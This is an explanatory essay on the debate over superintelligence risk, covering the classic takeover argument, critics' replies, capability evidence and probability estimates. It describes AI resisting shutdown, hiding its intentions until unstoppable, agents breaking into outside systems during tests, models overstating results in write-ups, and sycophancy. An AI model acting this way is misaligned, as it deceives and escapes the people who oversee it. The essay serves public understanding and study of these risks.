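# Whether to Worry About Superintelligence or Focus on How AI Is Built and Deployed

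## What is the dispute about?

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually every field of thought. Nobody has built one, but several AI companies are trying to. Some leading researchers, including people inside those companies, think such a system could kill everyone. Other researchers answer that this is speculation about machines that may never exist. They want to focus on how companies design and test the AI systems people already use, what companies allow those systems to do, and who monitors the results.

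An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. In the argument over AI, people mostly mean extinction, though they use the term loosely. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who warns about AI, treats "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" dangers as the same thing, and that Joy Buolamwini, who criticises such warnings, shifts between weapons, individual deaths and structural violence. The distinctions matter because someone can think extinction very unlikely and still expect a catastrophe that kills millions.

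Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. The system does not have to be malicious or conscious. In a small-scale example, a company sets a system to raise sales and the system learns to mislead customers.

Implementation covers the decisions people make about a system's design, testing, permissions, uses and monitoring. A hospital that installs a diagnostic model has to decide whether the model may order tests or only suggest them, what happens when its diagnosis differs from a doctor's, and who will check its error rate a year later. Much of the damage AI does today, such as biased decisions and unsafe advice, depends on choices like these.

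### The classic argument for worry

The case for worry has a standard form, which Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct from several decades of writing. Condensed, it has four steps.

1. Goals are hard to specify. People cannot write down exactly what they want, and a system that pursues what they did write down may do something perverse. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too.
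2. Most goals make the same few things useful. A system cannot finish any task once somebody has switched it off, and nearly every task goes better with more resources and more intelligence. So a system is likely to pursue self-preservation and resources as intermediate aims, whatever its final aim.
3. Self-improvement could be fast. Designing AI systems is intellectual work. A system that does this work better than people could design a better system, which could design a better one again.
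4. A far more capable system could resist correction. When people notice that the system is not doing what they meant, they will try to shut it down or change its goals. Step 2 gives the system a reason to stop them, and step 3 gives it the means, since it would plan, persuade and find weaknesses better than they do.

The third step is the oldest. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the mathematician Irving John Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" in machine design. He thought it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. A widely quoted passage comes from a later paper, usually dated to 1965. There he called the first "ultraintelligent" machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Scientific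 American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*). Good supported building such a machine, and *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

Good made his claim conditional on the machine being docile. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave reasons to expect that this condition would not be met. One reason is what he calls instrumental convergence, meaning that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. He added that a superintelligence might hide its intentions until nobody could stop it, in which case good behaviour in tests would prove little.

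Every step contains a "could" or a "likely", and people who take the danger seriously disagree about how much the argument proves. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies building these systems. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that people who offer the argument as proof that AI will inevitably seek power are mistaking a vague conceptual story for evidence. The argument assumes a machine that single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, whereas his company's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from human writing. He still worries, but on the weaker premise that AI systems behave in strange ways their makers do not predict, and that some of this behaviour will be both persistent and destructive.

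AI could also lead to disaster without superintelligence or misalignment, because an ordinary model might help somebody make a biological or chemical weapon. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers used a drug-design system to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. A person can find all four steps unconvincing and still want strict controls on AI help with such weapons.

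### Four replies

Critics have at least four replies to the classic argument: that the danger is not real, that it is too uncertain to act on, that it is too early to act, and that talking about it does harm. Critics often make several of these replies at once, and no single finding could confirm or refute them all. For example, in a 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute called the extinction claim "very unlikely and speculative", doubted that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values, and said the whole subject takes attention from more important things.

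Whether the danger is real depends on whether anybody can build a superintelligence, whether training produces goals its makers did not intend, and whether people keep the power to switch it off. The evidence has to come from computer science and from the behaviour of actual systems. Optimists in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) argue, for example, that even the strongest AI would need people to build and operate things in the physical world, which would make the most dangerous attempts easy to stop. One can test this factual claim by looking for counterexamples. The common objection that AI is nowhere near consciousness does not address the argument, because none of the four steps involves consciousness.

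Another reply is that nobody can reliably estimate the probability. "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy", a July 2024 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, takes this position. The relevant evidence is how forecasters reach their numbers, how far they agree, and how accurate their past forecasts have been. This reply is hard to reconcile with the previous one, because if nobody can estimate the probability, nobody can say that it is tiny. *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation*, a September 2026 piece in the newsletter Big Technology, calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and the percentages guesswork, but it also calls it unwise to discount the fears completely and rejects the idea that the warnings are marketing.

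The best-known statement of the view that it is too early to worry about superintelligence comes from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In *The case against killer robots*, an interview published by Splinter in February 2015, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People might be dying of overpopulation there hundreds of years from now, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng repeated the comparison at a San Francisco conference in March 2016. As the headline suggests, he was more worried about job losses.

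Ng allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he thought it was too early to worry. He argued that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, because translation programs had read more text than any person could in a lifetime and still translated far worse than people did. That evidence is now out of date. By September 2026, the Los Angeles Times was reporting that AI systems were answering mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Of the four replies, only "too early" becomes outdated with time, so anyone who holds it has to keep checking it against current systems. It also depends on how long the precautions take, since a danger twenty years away is not remote if the defence against it takes twenty-five.

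The claim that talk of extinction does harm is about how journalists, legislators and investors respond to it, so it could be true or false whether or not the danger is real. Supporting the claim requires evidence that the talk caused the harm, not just that both happened at the same time. For example, investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was spreading. Swoboda and colleagues see no evidence that the talk attracted the money, and think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both. The critics also disagree about what the harm is, and make nearly opposite predictions about what legislators will do. Some say that doomsday talk weakens the demand for regulation, while others suspect AI companies of using it to encourage regulation that would keep out new competitors.

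A person can accept some of these replies and reject others, as Amodei does. He believes that the danger is real and that the time to act is now, but also that some talk about the danger did harm. In his view, people making sensational claims in 2023 and 2024 provoked a backlash by demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them.

### How the argument reached politics

The fear that machines will take over is much older than AI. Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world, and Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in 1951 that he expected thinking machines to take control eventually. Bostrom's book popularized the idea, and by 2015 Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had all voiced concern. Ng's remark about Mars was a reply to people like Hawking and Musk.

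The dispute became political within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In March 2023, Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most advanced AI. In May, after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, complained that science fiction was being presented as science. They pointed to the risks that experts had been describing for years.

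Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released the Statement on AI Risk. Its signatories declared in a single sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included more than a hundred professors of AI, among them Hinton and Bengio, as well as the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement doesn't specify a mechanism, date or policy, so people who agreed about very little else could sign it.

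The journal *Nature* answered in June with an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". As Swoboda and colleagues summarise it, the editors had two complaints. The first was that doomsday talk feeds a race between nations to develop AI, which encourages investment and weakens calls for regulation. The second was that it lets a narrow group of technology executives dominate the discussion and shuts other people out. The editors closed by calling "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive. Both complaints concern the effects of talking about the danger, not whether it exists. Within weeks, the philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly made a related objection in *Nature and the Machines* (2023), arguing that the journal had no body of expertise entitling it to dismiss the risk.

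Governments at first sided with those who warned of catastrophe. In November 2023, 28 of them, including the United States and Britain, signed an agreement at Bletchley Park in England that noted the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from AI models (Tech Brew, 2025). A second meeting, in Seoul in May 2024, continued the work. France hosted the next one in Paris in February 2025 and renamed it the AI Action Summit. The summit's chief, Anne Bouverot, dismissed existential risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. The American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Within days Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, as the political theorist Rob Reich noted in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting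 Policy Landscape* (2025).

Some critics were delighted, including MacCarthy (2025), who teaches at Georgetown University and saw an opportunity to marginalise existential risk permanently. But attention did not shift to present harms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended the summit, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that discussion of current harms was also "notably muted", and that the United States had reportedly insisted that the final statement mention neither existential risk nor the environmental impact of AI. If talk of extinction had been crowding out other concerns, removing it should have made some room for them. This is only weak evidence against the *Nature* view, because it comes from a single summit, and the new American administration and a wave of investment announcements could also explain the result.

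The retreat lasted about a year and a half. In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested broke into outside companies' systems. In September, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that the field was gambling with people's lives. Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for a slower pace. The Tribune's *TechTonic* reported that President Trump dismissed the warnings, arguing that staying ahead of China mattered more.

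### Who is on which side

People who expect danger from AI disagree about how great it is and what to do about it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. David Krueger, who runs a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, told the Los Angeles Times that "we need to stop AI now". Amodei thinks humanity has good odds if it acts carefully, and prefers limited rules until there is stronger evidence.

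Researchers who study AI's present harms object to the focus on superintelligence. Timnit Gebru, one of the best known, has called the extinction story a diversion by the people who put billions into AI companies. Jack Stilgoe of University College London, writing in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, warns against building regulation around "a future fantasy" and neglecting the hard work of governing the AI that exists. These critics generally want tighter control of the industry.

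In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet. In what they call the normal technology view, AI is transformative, but it is a tool rather than a separate species. They mean this as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it, so a critic could accept the description but doubt the prediction. Their position also differs from a concern with present harms. They call this work more forward looking than their earlier project, *AI Snake Oil*, which criticized dubious products already on the market.

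Some politicians and industry leaders think that regulation will make the United States lose its lead in AI. Like Gebru and Stilgoe, they have a low opinion of extinction talk, but they would oppose most of what those two want done.

Critics of extinction talk therefore belong to more than one camp, and the left alone includes people on both sides of the main dispute. On 14 September 2026, two American outlets published opposing responses to the same news. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, accused the industry of diverting attention from data centres and AI weapons while its executives grew rich. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers of *The Nation* to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

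## Is superintelligence a coherent idea and a realistic prospect?

The classic argument for worrying about superintelligence depends on the possibility of a machine far more capable than people. Some critics think the idea of such a machine is incoherent. They argue that intelligence, unlike height, is not a single quantity that a mouse has a little of, a person has more of, and a machine could have a thousand times more of. If they are right, we can reject the argument without examining any actual AI system.

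The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has been sceptical of AI doom since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, challenged him to a public debate. Alexander had co-written *AI 2027*, a forecast published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent system waits until people think they have solved alignment, gives them cures for most diseases, and then kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined the debate, calling such events "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and defended his claim that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous".

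### Pinker's objection

In a passage of the letter that Alexander later quoted, Pinker complains that people who predict superintelligence start with animals, move up through dull humans and smart humans to AI, and keep going until they reach omniscience. He thinks no such scale exists, because intelligence consists of mechanisms that are each "good at solving some problems but not others". A pocket calculator multiplies better than any person but can do little besides arithmetic. A bat finds moths in the dark by echo, which no physicist can do. It is hard to see what anyone would learn by adding these abilities up. Robbins (2026) raises the same objection, "Smarter at what?", in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire written in Rand's voice.

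He also thinks that every intelligent system is "inherently limited by knowledge about the world attainable only by observation and experimentation". For example, a machine cannot discover the side effects of a new drug by thinking harder, because somebody has to give the drug to patients and wait. This objection is separate from the one about mechanisms and would still apply if intelligence turned out to be a single quantity.

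*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay by Mike Brock in Notes from the Circus, sharpens the measurement problem by arguing that nobody has shown there is a scale on which equal steps are equal amounts of intelligence. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring conceded that intelligence, as a measurable capacity, is what the tests test. When the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected expert definitions, they found about seventy, and no two quite agreed. Yet Sam Altman and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, have both made claims that need such a scale. Altman has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that went into it. Aschenbrenner ranked models by school grade, from a preschooler for GPT-2 to a smart high schooler for GPT-4, and extrapolated from there.

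### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander answered the letter with an argument meant to avoid philosophy. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, in the ordinary sense of the word, and that the process that produced the improvement will soon produce GPT-7, GPT-8 and GPT-9. In his view, progress will level off at some point, but nobody has a good reason to think that it will level off just below human ability.

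Alexander then went through Pinker's record. In 2022 both took part in a long argument about GPT-3, along with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson recalled in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by the model's blunders and the two Scotts by its abilities. Marcus had found that the models of the time could not reliably say how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. Alexander expected larger models to stop making such mistakes, and Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 later answered the trophy question correctly. In 2023 Pinker noted that the latest systems could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted they would improve exponentially. He now admits that he underestimated how capable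 language models would become, according to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, IT之家's Chinese news summary of his letter.

Pinker's bad forecasts somewhat weaken his conceptual argument, though bad forecasts do not usually refute one. He argued that it is a mistake to extrapolate along a single scale, but the people who did so predicted the next four years better than he did.

Alexander also offers evidence that the scale measures something real. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the shared component g, for general intelligence. He cites studies that find something similar in rats, primates and birds. He also cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who by his account found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variance in AI models' scores on benchmarks ranging from grammar to trivia to software engineering. The models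 that translate best also write the best sonnets and forecast political events best, often without much specific training in either.

### What a common factor shows

If AI models that score well on one test tend to score well on the others, a weighted average of each model's scores can summarize most of the results. This average is the common factor. When it explains 80% of the variance, its correlation with the scores on a typical test is about 0.89 (the square root of 0.8), and the scatter it leaves unexplained is a little under half as wide as the original spread. A model that is far ahead on the factor will therefore almost certainly be ahead on most of the individual tests. This counts against the idea that each new ability is unrelated to the others.

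A common factor in test scores does not count against Pinker's claim about mechanisms. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that such a factor can appear even when there is no general ability. If the mind contains many small, independent abilities and each test draws on a large sample of them, any two tests will share some, so their scores will be correlated. Something like this could be true of language models. A company that trains a bigger model on more data improves thousands of small mechanisms at once, and the factor may mostly reflect how much the company spent. Pinker can therefore be right about what intelligence consists of but wrong that progress in one field is little evidence of progress in another.

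A common factor also doesn't show how far the scale goes. Among children aged three to fifteen, height, vocabulary and running speed all rise together, and one factor would explain most of the differences between them. Extending that trend to age fifty would predict adults far taller than any real ones. A factor describes only the cases in the data, which included no superhuman general system. It also doesn't cover abilities that nobody has written a test for. Evidence that machines can surpass people has to come from machines doing so on one task after another.

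Alexander's last reply concerns vagueness. He recalls *On The Impossibility Of Super-Sized Machines* (2017), a parody of arguments like Pinker's in which Garfinkel and colleagues argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human because size has many dimensions. A snake can be much longer than a person but only a few inches tall, and nobody can say whether a short, fat man is bigger than a tall, thin one. Despite such cases, a cruise ship is obviously bigger than a person.

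The joke works because the ship is longer, wider, taller and heavier than the person, so nobody has to decide how much length counts against weight. Superintelligence can be understood the same way, because people could compare a machine with human experts field by field without combining the results into a single score. A machine that outdid the best mathematicians, chemists, generals and salespeople at their own work would qualify whether or not intelligence is one thing. The definition does not require omniscience, although Pinker attributes that idea to his opponents.

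So the idea is coherent, but Brock's complaint does apply to the habit of reading dates off a chart. Comparing performances is enough to show that a machine is better than people at chemistry, but predicting that it will be twice as intelligent by 2028 requires a scale for measuring intelligence, which we don't have.

Pinker's point about experiments also holds, though it limits how fast a machine could improve more than how capable it could eventually become. Human scientists have to run experiments too, and some still know vastly more than others. A machine might learn more from each experiment, or from existing data. How much this helps will vary by field. In mathematics, a computer can check an answer without any new observations, while a drug trial has to wait for the disease to run its course. Pinker (2026) maintained his opposition in his November rejoinder, *Will We All Go Together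 When We Go?*, and Robbins summarises his position there as the view that intelligence is a mechanism, not an elixir. That seems correct, but a mechanism can still be better than a human brain at nearly everything the brain does.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the word "superintelligence" for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* they agree with Pinker that nobody can rank different species on a one-dimensional scale of intelligence, but they think power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, matters more for anyone worried about AI. Human biology has hardly changed since prehistoric times, yet people can now alter the planet's climate because they have accumulated knowledge and tools. If the word refers to power, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors.

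Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, without the word "superintelligence", the worry separates into two causal steps. Rising capability might give AI systems more and more power, and more power might lead to a loss of control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but deny that power follows automatically. A system may be able to plan a factory, but it needs money, land, permits and workers to build one, all of which people can withhold. People can also use AI to increase their own power, as they did with earlier tools.

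Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superhuman skill is possible in every task. Chess leaves a lot of room to improve on the best human players, but many real-world tasks may not, because the outcome depends on chance or on information nobody has. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions are useful because they can be tested. If they hold, a system could be superhuman in science without being much better than trained people at this kind of persuasion.

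The distinction between capability and power exposes a gap in the classic argument. Its fourth step goes from "better at planning" to "able to resist correction", but intelligence alone doesn't get a prisoner out of prison. The gap is narrower for software, because capability is one way to gain power in a networked economy. A program that finds flaws in other programs can gain access that nobody gave it, as some AI agents did during tests in the summer of 2026. Companies may also grant the access themselves, since a system that can spend money and run code is more useful than one that can't. Tools have made people powerful because people decided how to use them, but an AI agent makes some of those decisions itself.

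### The evidence on capability

Superintelligence may be a coherent idea without being a realistic prospect. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, Mohamed El Louadi (2025) compared the classic argument with the evidence from 2023 to 2025. He concluded that sixty years after Good's speculation, nobody had observed any of the things the argument requires: sustained recursive self-improvement (AI that keeps building better AI), autonomous strategic awareness, and lethal misalignment that people cannot fix. Current models, he wrote, remained "narrow, statistically trained artefacts". He therefore classed job losses, bias and the concentration of power as observable risks, and superintelligence and self-improvement as speculative ones.

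The word "narrow" no longer fits AI well. *AI #189*, an issue of Zvi's weekly newsletter, reports that in early October 2026 OpenAI published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. Computing time averaged three hours per question. An internal OpenAI model also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In November Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It first ran to 17.4 million lines, but Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000, according to *AI #196*.

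These results refute the old argument that a model trained on human writing could only recombine what people had already written, so human ability would be a natural ceiling.

Mathematics suits machines unusually well, though, because they can keep trying and check for certain whether they have succeeded. Broader measures are more mixed. The research group Epoch AI's Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into a single score, much like the common factor. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, up from 169, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then matched it, Zvi reported in *AI #195*. Epoch found in September that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since 2024, so a five-point gain is large. The units are arbitrary, however, and no score marks the arrival of superintelligence, the point where a system becomes superhuman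 in every field.

The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced it by giving AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measuring how often the agent's result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best system listed still fell short of the human professional on most jobs, in the same month that another Anthropic result settled a mathematical question open since 1859.

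Pinker would have some reason to call this a vindication, because the abilities of these machines do not follow the human pattern. A person who could prove the Riemann hypothesis could presumably also do most freelance jobs with some practice. Alexander agrees that AI is "spiky", much better than people at some things and worse at others, but says that if all its abilities keep rising, even the weakest will eventually pass the human level. The index gives him some support, since AI's weak spot, freelance work, improved about sixteenfold in thirteen months. We would need a reason to expect that improvement to stop, and his critics have not given one that applies to freelance work but not to mathematics. Slow adoption by businesses does not count, because it concerns how people use AI rather than what it can do.

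No superintelligence existed at the end of 2026. But a system that outperforms people in virtually every field looks much more like something engineers could build than it did when El Louadi wrote, and the burden of proof has shifted towards those who say it cannot be built.

### Capability is not a motive

None of this evidence shows what such a system would do. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, would not reveal the goals of the machine that produced it. According to IT之家, Pinker thinks that scenarios like the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that destroys humanity to make more paperclips, confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He is right that intelligence does not imply such a desire, but the classic argument is a different one, that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. That claim needs a separate answer.

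El Louadi uses evidence about current models to challenge the theory that AI systems will coldly pursue resources. He points to sycophancy, models' tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. He sees this excessive deference as the opposite of what the theory predicts. He adds that rates of catastrophic failure had been falling by orders of magnitude every year under standard techniques.

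Sycophancy is odd evidence for El Louadi's case because it is itself a form of misalignment. Developers wanted accurate answers, but training produced systems that favour answers users will approve of. The misalignment is mild, and companies have ways of reducing it. El Louadi can still fairly say that nobody had observed misalignment that was both lethal and impossible to correct. That remained true at the end of 2026, even after the summer's break-ins.

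Pinker still sees dangers in AI. According to IT之家, these include bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unrestrained AI agents, and he favors careful safety engineering with independent oversight. Robbins says that Pinker and Alexander both consider AI dangerous and want it regulated but not banned, so they disagree only about what kind of thing it is. This somewhat understates their disagreement, since they are far apart on extinction. Still, a reader could accept everything Alexander says about AI's capability and agree with Pinker about its motives.

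### Is AI improving itself?

El Louadi's argument about self-improvement has held up best of all his arguments, though some of his evidence for it is weak. He argues that progress has been smooth, with no sign of a take-off, and shows a chart of an "observed loss trajectory" (loss measures how badly a model predicts text). He calculated this trajectory from the growth in the computing power that companies use for training, using a 2020 formula that relates computing power to loss, instead of measuring the losses. The line would be straight however well the models performed, so it could not have shown an acceleration due to better methods.

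He also reports diminishing returns. Research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, while annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains were bound to shrink as models approached that limit, and the smaller gains do not necessarily mean that progress slowed.

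His appeal to sixty years without an explosion is also weaker than it sounds. Good expected the explosion to begin once a machine could design machines better than people can. For nearly all of those sixty years, no machine came close to that. Believers and sceptics alike would therefore have expected no explosion, so its absence is little evidence against the theory.

OpenAI published its record of actual losses in November 2026. Avvenire's *Intelligenza artificiale e intelligenza umana, oltre la logica del quoziente intellettivo* (2026) gives a figure of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for current models, where lower is better. OpenAI calls this measure the closest thing a model has to an IQ. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculated from the data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This does not establish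 what caused the faster decline, which could reflect an unusually productive period for human researchers.

*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, from the economics newsletter Noahpinion, describes the dispute over whether AI is responsible for faster AI progress. METR studied Anthropic's internal progress and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of an acceleration that began in late 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, which does not mean that AI did 80% of the research. The estimate relies on Anthropic's private data and its own index of capability. The technologist Ramez Naam argued in September that AI could automate only short chunks of the research process and that there was no sign yet of faster progress, though OpenAI's figures make the second claim look doubtful. The economists Luis Garicano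 and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated but find that each further gain takes more resources than the last. They estimate that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

Diminishing returns do not by themselves rule out an explosion, which depends on whether research speeds up faster than it gets harder. Suppose each improvement lets AI do research 10% faster, and the next improvement takes 5% more work. Each improvement then takes a little less time than the one before. If the first takes a month, any number of them could fit within 22 months, though in practice this would continue only until the system ran into a physical limit, such as a shortage of chips. If the next improvement instead takes 20% more work, each one takes longer than the last, and progress slows down even though AI is still doing the research. METR's guess concerns how much AI speeds up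 research, the economists' estimate concerns how much harder research gets, and neither figure is known well.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the speed-up to outweigh the factors working against it. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, in that persistence will turn up many easy gains, and he points out that AI failed at four-digit addition in 2023 and has since solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Epoch AI tested something close to this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human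 method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent one.

This fits El Louadi's observation, a year earlier, that people, not models, had conceived every major new architecture. It also fits Pinker's point about experiments, because a proof checker can check a proof immediately, while testing a new training method requires training models, which costs money. However, the two models that failed the clean test were no longer the best available, and given AI's progress in mathematics over the past year, it would be rash to assume that the next models will also fail.

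Superintelligence could also arrive without an intelligence explosion. Alexander's argument works just as well if human engineers build each new generation of AI. Self-improvement matters mainly because it affects how fast AI develops, and people with twenty years to notice and correct mistakes are in a better position than people with twenty months.

Narayanan, who had described AI as a normal technology for the foreseeable future, said in July 2026 that his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. Faster progress alone would not show that this had happened, since companies are also spending more and hiring more researchers. The sign would be progress that keeps accelerating while the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stay about the same.

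## Can the probability of an AI catastrophe be estimated well enough to guide policy?

People can measure how fast AI is progressing, but it is much harder to estimate the chance that progress ends in catastrophe. Experts' estimates cover almost the whole range. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, estimates a 99% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the chance is effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites both figures. "P(doom)" is slang in AI research for a person's estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe.

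Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not act on either figure, or on any figure in between. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they grant that a 10% chance of extinction over a few decades would make the problem a top priority if anyone had good grounds for the number. They object to basing laws on such estimates, but not to forecasting as an academic exercise or to companies using forecasts. A government that limits what people may do owes them a reason, they argue, and a forecaster's hunch is a weak one. For example, a ban on releasing AI models that anyone can download would certainly disadvantage the people who use them, and those people could fairly ask how the number was estimated.

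### Where a number could come from

Most estimates of risk come from counting past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a different reference class might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, argues that even events that look unique have reference classes. A Greek exit from the euro, for instance, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

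Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting from similar past events works tolerably well in geopolitics, but they think extinction by AI is much less like anything that has happened before. People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. We can't learn from any of these whether anybody will build a superintelligence or whether people would lose control of it. Counting the deaths that AI has already caused would not help either. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that there are too few to establish a trend, and that a trend would describe current AI, not the future systems people worry about.

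Forecasters can sometimes estimate the probability of an unprecedented event by modelling its causes. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They also use data from nuclear tests to help calculate how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI needs by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such assumptions are far shakier than the ones about asteroids and don't address loss of control.

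The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to model loss of control by splitting it into steps. Rose Hadshar lists his figures for the period to 2070 in a summary of AI forecasts. He gave a 65% chance that it becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that plans strategically, and an 80% chance that people then have strong incentives to build and deploy it. He gave a 40% chance that systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that do, and a 65% chance that some deployed systems then cause something like a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. Multiplying the four gives about 14%.

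The method lets other people identify which step they disagree with. However, the probability given to each step is a judgement, and small errors compound when the four figures are multiplied. Lowering all four by a quarter would give an answer of about 4%, and raising them all by a quarter would give 33%.

That leaves expert judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor think has the same two problems, because a forecaster with no relevant cases and no good model has nothing to base a judgement on. They read the explanations that participants wrote in a large forecasting tournament in 2022 and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer, such as that an AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, or might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25%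 to 12%.

They also suspect these hunches are too high on average. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about doom may be more likely to take up forecasting. They leave aside the reasons forecasters might guess too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictive laws. That is a reasonable rule for deciding who has to justify a law, but it doesn't affect how likely extinction is.

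### Why a good track record proves little

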